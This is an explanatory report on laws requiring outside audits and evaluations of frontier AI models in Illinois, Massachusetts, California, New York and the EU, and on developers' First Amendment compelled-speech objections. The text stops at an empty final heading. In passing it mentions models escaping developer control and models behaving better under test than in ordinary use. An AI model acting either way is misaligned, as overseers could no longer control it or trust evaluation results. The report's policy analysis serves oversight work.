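# Mandatory third-party evaluation of frontier AI models and the compelled-speech question

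## Evaluations, audits and the compelled-speech objection

In third-party evaluation of frontier AI, people outside an AI company test its most capable models and judge how dangerous they are. American developers have so far mostly agreed to this voluntarily, but state legislators have begun to require outside scrutiny and publication of the results. Illinois became the first state to mandate independent audits when its governor signed a law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A proposal in Massachusetts would add mandatory tests of the models themselves.

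A developer that does not want to publish such a report can argue that the Constitution ordinarily bars the government from forcing a private party to speak. As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on that argument in a case about an audit or evaluation mandate. The closest case is *xAI v. Bonta*, which is now on appeal and concerns a challenge to a California law on training-data disclosure.

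Statutes usually define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and the common threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward that total. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which in Illinois are those with annual gross revenues above $500 million, according to *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a summary of the act by the law firm Cooley.

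These laws concern catastrophic risk, which the engrossed Illinois text defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A large developer must write and publish a safety framework that explains how it will assess and manage such risks.

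An audit checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework, while an evaluation assesses what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold and what risk remains. Suppose a developer called Larkfield promises in its framework to test for cyberattack skills before every release. An auditor might find from Larkfield's records that it skipped the test for its latest model. An evaluator might test the model and find that it gives users expert-level help with breaking into a hospital network. Neither finding implies the other, because Larkfield could run every promised test and still release a dangerous model, or skip one on a model that turns out to be harmless. The auditor mostly compares the developer's records with its promises, while the evaluator has to decide what "expert-level" means and whether the testers tried hard enough.

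*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" broadly, to cover both checking a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the text of the proposed amendment, distinguishes an "independent audit of compliance" from an "independent evaluation" of the models. This distinction makes the legal questions easier to follow.

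### How an outside evaluation runs

Outsiders can test some models without the developer's help. The nonprofit evaluator METR, for example, has studied the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement. But most of the exercises listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* were partnerships, because developers control access to their unreleased models and internal records. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined one of Anthropic's risk reports, drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it started giving a METR team "employee-like access", as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

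The evaluator then tests the model. To measure the cyberattack risk at Larkfield, a team might have the model try to break into a practice network, with the model's safeguards on and then off, and compare its performance with that of skilled people. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read their chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to measure. A model may also behave better under test than in ordinary use.

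To judge risk from test scores, someone has to weigh them against the safeguards, the likely attackers and whatever the tests missed, and competent people can reach different conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

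The evaluator now writes a draft, which the developer reviews before publication to point out factual errors and remove confidential material. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to let the company point out errors, as long as this gives it no undue influence over the conclusions. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which of their non-public evidence METR might disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public text.

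METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, shows how much becomes public at that stage. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether any finding relied heavily on the redacted material. METR published its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. The public also got a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

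### Why outsiders, and why publication is a separate choice

Without outside evaluators, everyone else has to take a developer's word that its product is safe. Brundage and colleagues call this "grading their own homework" and point to a conflict of interest, since the company that decides whether a model is too risky to release is also racing to release it. Its safety staff may be pressured to narrow a test or sign off early. Outsiders also bring skills and skepticism that a close-knit team may lack. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) find the same reasoning in SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it empowers government bodies to check the companies' claims.

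A third-party evaluator is useful only if the developer cannot pressure it. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and they rule out anyone who holds equity in the company being evaluated. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

A legislature that requires testing must still decide who should see the results. It could require the tests without any disclosure, and they would still do some good. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. The legislature could instead require that a regulator receive the report and keep it confidential. The engrossed Illinois bill requires developers to post the audit report on their websites with redactions, but to send a state agency confidential summaries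 of the risks from their internal use of models. The state's freedom-of-information law does not cover those summaries.

The case for publishing is that outsiders' judgments also need checking. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop while everyone relies on opaque judgment. But Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to let evaluators see the material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also think many details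 should stay confidential, and propose a redacted version for the public and a full one for boards, executives and sometimes regulators.

The constitutional objection is to the duty to publish. Larkfield could let the evaluator into its offices, hand over the model, answer every question, and still go to court over the order to post the report on its website.

### The First Amendment and its three tests

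The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech. It binds Congress and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, the states, but not private parties. Larkfield therefore does not violate the First Amendment if its contract forbids an evaluator to publish, but a state may violate it by ordering Larkfield to publish.

Companies have speech rights, as individuals do. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that barred corporations from spending money to influence most referendums. The First Amendment also protects the right not to speak. The classic case is *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), in which the Court held that public schools could not make pupils salute the flag and recite the pledge of allegiance. Compelled speech is expression that the government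 forces a person or company to make, carry or pay for, and it need not express a belief. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026) that the government regulates a company's speech when it makes the company publish information about its products. A transparency law therefore has to pass First Amendment review.

Courts have upheld many laws that compel disclosure, including a requirement that labels tell shoppers which country their meat came from. The outcome often depends on which of three tests the court applies.

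Courts by default apply strict scrutiny to laws that dictate what a speaker must say. Few laws survive this test, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Even if the interest is compelling, courts will strike down the law if the state could reach its goal with less interference in speech.

The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech, which is mainly speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. It comes from a 1980 case in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on utility advertising that promoted electricity use. Speech that misleads or promotes something illegal gets no protection. For other commercial speech, the government's interest must be substantial, and the regulation must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Lawyers call this intermediate scrutiny,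 which, like strict scrutiny, counts as "heightened".

The *Zauderer* test, the most lenient, covers required disclosures in commercial speech. In the 1985 case, an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require him to disclose this. Under the test, a required disclosure must be purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. The state does not have to show that it chose the least intrusive method. Most disclosure laws survive once a court decides that *Zauderer* applies, although judges disagree about how far the test reaches beyond misleading advertisements.

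A challenger first has to show that the law affects its speech. The government then bears the burden of proof under each of the tests, though how much it has to prove differs. The Supreme Court placed that burden on the government for commercial speech in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993). It did the same for the last part of the *Zauderer* test, whether a disclosure requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome, in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), a case about compulsory notices at pregnancy centers.

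### The objection

Put as an argument against a publication mandate, the compelled-speech objection runs:

1. The mandate compels the developer to speak.
2. The speech is not commercial, or it is not purely factual and uncontroversial.
3. The mandate therefore faces heightened scrutiny.
4. The mandate fails that scrutiny, and so it is unconstitutional.

In Larkfield's case, the first premise describes an order to post, on the company's own website, an outsider's finding that its model helps people break into hospitals. Under the second premise, if a report on catastrophic risk is not commercial speech, because it proposes no sale, strict scrutiny applies. If it is commercial speech but contains disputed judgments, *Zauderer* does not apply and the state has to meet the *Central Hudson* test. For the fourth premise, the developer would argue that the state can protect the public with less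 compelled speech, for instance by having a regulator read the report in confidence.

A state can answer the whole objection by refuting the first premise. If it refutes only the second, it must still show under *Zauderer* that the disclosure is justified and not unduly burdensome.

Developers also have a property objection. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Publication permanently destroys it. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, and a developer can argue that a law forcing it to publish its trade secrets is such a taking. Anthropic gave a related commercial reason for its redactions to METR's October assessment, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

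A developer can object to being compelled to speak or to losing a secret, and either objection can arise without the other. If a state agency published Larkfield's training methods, Larkfield would lose its secret without having to say anything. If Larkfield had to post a one-line notice that its model gives expert-level help with cyberattacks, it could still object to the compelled speech, even though the notice might reveal no secret.

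## What enacted laws require of developers and auditors

Illinois remains the only American state that requires frontier developers to be audited. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that most of the act follows a template California and New York had already adopted, with the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions. The audit requirement is the main addition. The European Union comes closer than any state to requiring outside tests of the models themselves, but the results go mostly to a regulator.

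### What the Illinois auditor checks

Under the text the Illinois General Assembly enacted, only large frontier developers need an auditor. The $500 million revenue test covers the previous calendar year and includes the revenue of the developer's affiliates, so a small lab inside a rich corporate group counts as large. A frontier developer below that threshold must still publish a basic transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

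The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. From that day, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement naming its main owners and paid its share of the state's administrative costs. The duties to have a safety framework and hire an auditor begin on January 1, 2028. A company that crosses the revenue threshold after that has 90 days before its audit duty starts. The developer must retain an auditor every year, but the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first published report could come well after January 2028.

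The auditor examines "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10 of the act, which contains the duties on frameworks and transparency. A large developer must follow its published framework and review it every year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the developer then applies, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the dangers of using models inside the company. Section 10 also requires a public summary of risk assessments with each new or substantially modified frontier model.

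Section 10 requires the auditor to check whether the developer kept to its own framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) correctly explains. It does not require the auditor to test a model. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the audits too broadly as "examining model risks and mitigations". The statute addresses outside evaluation only through the framework, which must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If Larkfield's framework commits it to an outside evaluation before each release, the auditor will check that the evaluation took place, but if the framework lets Larkfield consult outsiders when it sees fit, the auditor has almost nothing to check.

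Because the act penalizes a company for breaking its own framework but sets no minimum level of safety for that framework, developers have a reason to promise less. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that several labs already publish commitments too vague to audit. The one modest check is that a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

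Another duty in Section 10 could lead auditors to assess the models themselves. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, although the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor checking compliance with the whole section has to ask whether Larkfield's public claim that its model is safe was reasonable, which is hard to answer without forming some view of the model. The act does not specify how far the auditor should go. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection fall outside the audit because those duties are in other sections.

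### Who may audit, and what the auditor sees

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. The state doesn't license auditors or approve the developer's choice.

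Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, as companies pay their financial auditors, but it may not make the fee depend on the results. The act does not specify whether a firm that also earns consulting fees from the developer has a "financial interest" in it. It also does not require developers to change auditors, so the same firm could audit Larkfield for twenty years. The report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it and explain how the firm manages them.

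The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may impose security rules that forbid copying, restrict note-taking, and require the auditor to read documents on the premises and maintain confidentiality. The clause does not mention staff interviews or use of the model. METR's reviews of Anthropic relied partly on the company's answers to written questions, and an Illinois auditor who wanted such answers would have to argue that "materials" includes them or get the developer to agree.

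### The report, its readers and the penalties

The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. It must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also give a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether the company has put senior people with real power in charge of them. Finally, it must name those who took part in the audit, disclose conflicts of interest, describe the methods and the kind of information reviewed, and include the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

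A list of names is factual, and a finding that Larkfield skipped a test it had promised to run usually is too. Deciding whether compliance was "substantial", or whether a safety officer has enough authority, takes judgment. A developer arguing that the lenient *Zauderer* standard doesn't apply would start with the passages that make those judgments.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post on its website a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". The act does not specify who writes the summary, but presumably the developer does, which would make it the company's own account of an outsider's findings. The developer redacts the report on grounds such as trade secrets and public safety.

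Under the text of the act, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and the Attorney General receive the same redacted copy of the audit report as the public. Both may later request access to the report, but only in redacted form. The act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from the freedom-of-information law, which suggests that legislators expected officials to have one at some point, but no clause entitles officials to demand one.

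A large developer that fails to commission the audit or publish a compliant report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply if it breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes a forbidden false statement. Only the Attorney General can sue. For the smallest company the act covers, $3 million is 0.6 percent of a year's revenue, and for the leading labs it is far less. The published report may hurt the developer more than the fine, because an auditor's finding that Larkfield departed from its framework gives the Attorney General evidence of a separate violation. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

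Illinois will also accept compliance with equivalent federal rules. The state's emergency agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that have a similar purpose to the act and are at least substantially equivalent to it on incident reporting and independent audits, so a federal law without an audit requirement would not qualify. A developer may then declare that it will follow the designated federal rule, and Illinois will treat it as compliant to the extent that it does. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also violates the Illinois act. The clause describes the federal audits as covering risk assessments and incident reporting, although Illinois's own audit does not cover incident reporting. Illinois chose to defer to federal rules in this way, and whether Congress could override the state law is a separate question.

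### The fight over the audit clause

In May and June 2026, trade associations tried to remove the audit clause or stop the bill, arguing mainly that nobody was qualified to do the audits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) told the governor in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) that AI compliance auditors lacked recognized certification standards, licensing and established oversight. It wanted Illinois to first study whether credible auditors existed and what standards they would apply, as Virginia had decided to do. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) went further, arguing that companies would have to hire auditors who did not exist, to apply standards that did not exist, or risk penalties of up to $3 million. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) also warned of a shortage of auditors and a lack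 of agreed standards.

Some legislators had similar doubts. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor. The sponsors then amended the bill to specify who could audit and what the audit should contain, add protections for proprietary information, and move the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Recommendations from Anthropic, the state emergency agency, Senate Republicans and the nonprofit Secure AI shaped the amendments. Curran later signed on as a chief co-sponsor.

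A representative of TechNet, another trade association, still objected, telling the committee that the bill would make private actors reach "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without national standards or certifications. Chamber of Progress argued that companies might have to share sensitive systems with auditors without clear standards, according to AI Directory.

The sponsors and their allies replied that the auditors already existed. The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) quotes Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who pointed to firms that do only AI verification and evaluation, and to traditional auditors such as Deloitte and KPMG. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, took the support of several large developers as a sign that they could work under the law. The NYU center added that companies and auditors had until 2028 to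 prepare, and that the mandate would create demand for expertise and standards.

The claim that nobody can do the audit Illinois actually requires looks exaggerated. Accountants have long had general standards for attesting that a company has complied with stated criteria, though nobody has written a version for AI safety frameworks. Checking whether Larkfield ran the tests it promised is familiar work, provided that someone on the audit team understands the tests. NetChoice also objected to provisions that are not in the enacted law, including a ban on deploying models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk". The confidentiality rules that a developer may impose on its auditor address the worry about sensitive systems fairly directly.

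The complaint about oversight of the auditors is stronger. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose and leaves investors to judge. But since 2002 the auditors of American public companies have answered to a dedicated regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their work and can punish them. Illinois has no such regulator for AI auditors. The complaint about subjectivity is also partly valid, and it matters for the constitutional dispute. With fewer settled standards, a published report depends more on one auditor's opinion, which makes it harder for the state to call the disclosure purely factual.

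Neither CCIA's letter nor NetChoice's testimony contains a First Amendment argument or mentions compelled speech, although NetChoice regularly challenges state internet laws on free-speech grounds and took one such case to the Supreme Court in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Omitting the argument before legislators does not prevent either association from raising it later in court.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known developers, both testified for the bill. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI said it would prefer national standards but that the laws in California, New York and Illinois were together creating "a de facto nationwide approach", a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". In a statement released by the Illinois Senate Democrats, Anthropic said it was proud to have been the first AI lab to back the bill and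 praised the addition of independent verification. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups and small AI companies, objected that the audit clause undermined the uniformity the three states had been aiming for, and it feared the cost to its members. Few of them are likely to be near the $500 million revenue threshold today, but the network's director, Jeremy Kudon, argued that AI companies are growing so fast that more of them will soon reach it.

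### California and New York leave the audit out

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2030. Amendments in 2025 removed that requirement to narrow the bill in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). They also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped assessments of risk from internal use from the public disclosures. Developers now send summaries of those assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

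SB 53 still requires a published framework and, with each new or substantially modified frontier model, a transparency report. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer can comply by stating that it used no outside evaluators, and if it did use them, it need not publish what they wrote. Illinois copied this provision and added the audit. The difference is large for a compelled-speech claim because SB 53 lets a developer describe its own assessments in its own words, while Illinois also makes it post a document that someone else wrote about it.

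In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) found that the legislature had repeatedly considered requiring independent audits, covering companion chatbots, health care and automated decisions as well as frontier models, but that none of these requirements had become law. The committee blamed the absence of rules on who may audit, what standards auditors must apply and how to hold them accountable, not a lack of interest. It quoted a letter in which CCIA, TechNet and two other business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said auditors should face professional consequences for misconduct and owe a duty of confidentiality.

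The state took up that problem in September 2026 with two laws about auditors. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the first gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2029 to open a public registry of AI auditors. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. A registered auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or take on an audit if another interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. The agency can remove a violator from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. The second law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the same agency to take steps by January 1, 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI models.

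Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire anyone. California has so far regulated auditors without mandating frontier audits, while Illinois mandates the audits but has almost no rules for auditors. A firm that audits a San Francisco developer to satisfy Illinois law could eventually need to register in California too, if the work meets the definition of a covered audit. Virginia has only asked for a study, but its legislators could take up a licensing bill in early 2027, according to the advocacy group Transparency Coalition in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*.

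The New York legislature originally passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with an audit clause similar to Illinois's, but the clause was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU center. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). It requires large developers to publish and maintain safety frameworks, as California does, and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It also creates a permanent office to oversee frontier developers. The office might eventually do some of the checking that Illinois assigns to private auditors, but Akerman notes that neither New York nor California yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework.

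### The European Union's code

The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center argues that the three state laws together move American regulation toward something comparable to the EU's AI Act. The European system differs on outside scrutiny, however, because Article 55 of the act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk" but does not say that outsiders must take part. The act places its heaviest duties on these models and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and there is no revenue test.

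The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details how developers can comply with the AI Act. The European Commission published it in July 2025, after independent experts drafted it. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act and show how it does so.

Developers that sign the safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A qualified evaluator needs expertise in the risk at issue, sound information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. A developer is exempt if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than another model whose risks have been fully assessed and found acceptable. It is also exempt if it looked early for evaluators, for example through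 a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risk is acceptable. This second exemption addresses the objection that trade associations raised in Illinois, where a developer that cannot find a competent auditor has no such exemption.

The results go first to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Around the time of release, the developer sends the Office a Model Report that covers its risk assessment and safeguards and includes any available reports from the outside evaluators. Under the code, evaluators control the publication of their own findings, and a developer does not endorse a report by passing it on. Developers publish only summarized versions of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may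 leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

| | What outsiders must review | How often | Who publishes | What may stay out of the public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Compliance with Section 10 of the act, including the developer's own framework | Every year from 2028 | The developer posts a summary and the auditor's redacted report | Trade secrets; material that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything other laws protect |
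| California, SB 53 | Nothing; the developer discloses how far outside evaluators took part | With each new or substantially modified frontier model | The developer, in its own transparency report | The same grounds as in Illinois; internal-use risk summaries go only to the state |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Nothing; a state office oversees developers | No audit cycle | The developer, in its own framework and reports | Largely as in California, whose template the law follows |
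| EU, Code of Practice | The model's systemic risks, unless one of two exceptions applies | For each new model, with later updates | The developer, in summary and only where necessary; the AI Office gets the fuller report | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |

A developer challenging a disclosure duty in Europe could invoke the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but not the First Amendment. Article 11 of the Charter protects freedom of expression, including for companies, but Article 52 permits limits that are set out in law, proportionate and in the general interest. European courts therefore weigh a disclosure duty against its purpose without first deciding which of three tests to apply. A developer would have stronger arguments under Article 16, which protects the freedom to conduct a business, and Article 17, which protects property and expressly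 covers intellectual property. The EU's Court of Justice has also treated the protection of business secrets as a general principle of EU law, for example in *Varec v Belgium* (2008).

The code's design supports the same conclusion. It does not require anyone to publish an outside evaluator's report, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials who receive one to keep trade secrets confidential. A developer is most likely to complain that the AI Office requested too much information or protected it poorly, or that a published summary reveals something valuable to competitors.

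## Proposed mandates to test the models themselves

An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer kept its promises. The European code calls for outside tests of models but doesn't require anyone to publish the testers' reports. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate voted for a bill that would go further than either. It would require large developers to hire outsiders to evaluate their models for catastrophic risk at least every 120 days, and would require those outsiders to publish their reports.

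The evaluation clause began as an amendment from Senator Rush. *Senate No. 3228*, the Massachusetts Senate's bill as passed, keeps the amendment's wording. The clause takes up a few pages of a long economic development bill that also covers speed cameras and electric bicycles. Its thresholds for frontier models and large developers match those in Illinois, and its definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same.

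### The developer's own risk report

A large developer would first have to publish its own report on the catastrophic risks from its models. The report must cover every frontier model the company has released and any internal model that is materially more capable than all of its released models. For each type of catastrophe, the company must summarize what its models can do, describe how it thinks the harm could happen, list its main safeguards and judge how much risk remains. It must update the report at least every 180 days and compare the new risk levels with the old ones.

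The developer must support its rating of the remaining risk with enough evidence and reasoning for "a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion". Under California's SB 53, Larkfield can summarize its cyberattack tests and their results. In Massachusetts, it would also have to explain why those results justify a rating such as "low".

The same bill lets the developer redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Much of the best evidence about a dangerous model probably falls into those categories, so someone who reads only the public version may be unable to reach any conclusion. An outside evaluator who has read the full version can at least tell the public whether the redacted material supports the rating.

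### What the evaluator has to judge

The developer must engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report, and in any case must have an evaluation done at least once every 120 days. A company that updates its risk report twice a year would therefore need at least three evaluations a year, and some would cover a risk report that had already been evaluated. Larkfield could avoid this repetition by updating its risk report every 120 days.

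Each evaluation must independently assess every type of catastrophic risk, taking into account the models' capabilities, the likely threats and the developer's safeguards. The evaluator must also assess how far the models can automate AI research and development, which METR studied at Anthropic in October. The worry is that automated research, though not one of the catastrophes the bill defines, could make them more likely or harder to monitor and prevent. A lab whose models do much of its research may develop dangerous capabilities faster than its safety staff can test for them.

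The evaluator then reviews the developer's latest risk report. It must judge whether the report is complete, whether its methods are rigorous, and whether the redactions were appropriate and how much they matter. It must also decide whether it disagrees with any of the report's claims, including the overall level of each risk. Suppose Larkfield rates its cyberattack risk as low and cuts five pages about its safeguards from the public version. The evaluator, which has read those pages, might write that the cuts were justified but the rating was too low, because its testers got around the safeguards in an afternoon. This would tell the public that the safeguards are weak without revealing how to defeat them.

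METR's voluntary reviews of Anthropic's risk reports already work much like this. Massachusetts would legally require every company above the revenue threshold to undergo such reviews.

The evaluator could not block a model's release. The bill does not require an evaluation before release, so Larkfield could launch a new model the day after one evaluation ended and wait almost four months for the next. It also does not forbid a company to keep selling a model that the evaluator considers dangerous. A bad finding might help the Attorney General show that the company's own statements about risk were misleading, but otherwise its only direct consequence is that people can read it. The provision's effect on safety therefore depends almost entirely on publication, the part most open to a First Amendment challenge.

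The bill would also require an annual compliance audit, in nearly the same words as the Illinois act. The evaluator, not the auditor, would examine the risk report.

### Access, independence and pay

Evaluators would get all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted documents and the developer's "most capable frontier models". The bill defines a frontier model by its training, not its release, so this includes unreleased models. Evaluators could also ask relevant questions, and the developer would have to give reasonable answers. The Illinois act gives its auditors no such right.

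The bill is less clear about what access to a model means. Larkfield might offer the interface its customers use, with all the safeguards on. The evaluator might want a version without them, to measure what the model could do for someone who had removed them. Testing only the customer version could miss most of the danger. The words "reasonably necessary" favor the evaluator, and the Attorney General could settle the matter by regulation. The developer may impose the same kinds of security rules as in Illinois.

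Massachusetts's independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois, which bar a financial interest between the two companies. In Massachusetts, an evaluator or auditor may have no "financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer or its affiliates. Before each engagement, it must certify its independence in writing to the developer and the Attorney General, and disclose who funds the work and any other recent work for the developer.

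Yet the developer would pay for the evaluation, at market rates and regardless of the result, unless the state finds another source of money. A small evaluation firm that earned most of its income from three Larkfield contracts a year would depend on Larkfield. METR avoids this problem by taking no payment for its risk assessments, but a mandate covering every large developer would require far more evaluators than donors are likely to support. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Attorney General to draw up a plan within a year for developing the field. The plan must set standards for evaluators' qualifications, explore licensing and, if the legislature provides the money, supplement evaluators' funding. The Attorney General may also rate evaluators on their rigor and their record of finding real problems.

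A developer may divide the work among several evaluators. Larkfield could hire a biosecurity laboratory to test whether its models help with pathogens, a security firm to test for cyberattacks and a third group to study loss of control, as long as together they covered everything and each stated the limits of its work. This would ease the shortage of evaluators that the trade associations warned about in Illinois, since few organizations are good at all three subjects. But no evaluator would then have to assess the company's safety as a whole.

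### Who publishes the report

The evaluator delivers its report to the developer and must publish a public version within 30 days, and the developer must post a link to that version on its website. For the audit, the same developer must itself post the auditor's redacted report and a summary of the findings. Whether a link counts as the developer's speech matters a great deal for the compelled-speech objection, and developers could more easily challenge the audit's posting requirement on that ground.

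The risk report is a simpler case because the developer has to write it in its own name and defend a judgment about how dangerous its products are. Even if a court treated the evaluator's report as the evaluator's speech alone, it would still have to decide whether the state may require the developer to write the risk report.

The bill does not specify who decides what to redact from the evaluator's report, or who prevails if the evaluator and the developer disagree. The public version may omit only what the bill allows developers to cut from their own documents. But the clause that allows those cuts gives the power to redact to the developer, for documents that the developer publishes, and the evaluator publishes this report. The bill also sets no minimum time between delivery and publication, so an evaluator could in principle publish its report the same afternoon it delivered it to Larkfield,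 before Larkfield had found the trade secrets in it. In practice, their contract would probably allow time for a review, as METR's agreements do.

The penalty clause has a larger gap. It sets the same fines as in Illinois for several violations, including failing to publish a required document, but it does not mention failing to hire an evaluator or refusing to give one access. If Larkfield hired nobody, the Attorney General would have to argue that it had failed to publish the required link, and Larkfield would reply that there was nothing to link to. An evaluator that never published its report would face no penalty.

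The start dates also conflict. The audit and evaluation duties begin on January 1, 2027, or 180 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. But the chapter that contains them takes effect on July 1, 2027.

### The bill's chances and the companies that disagree about it

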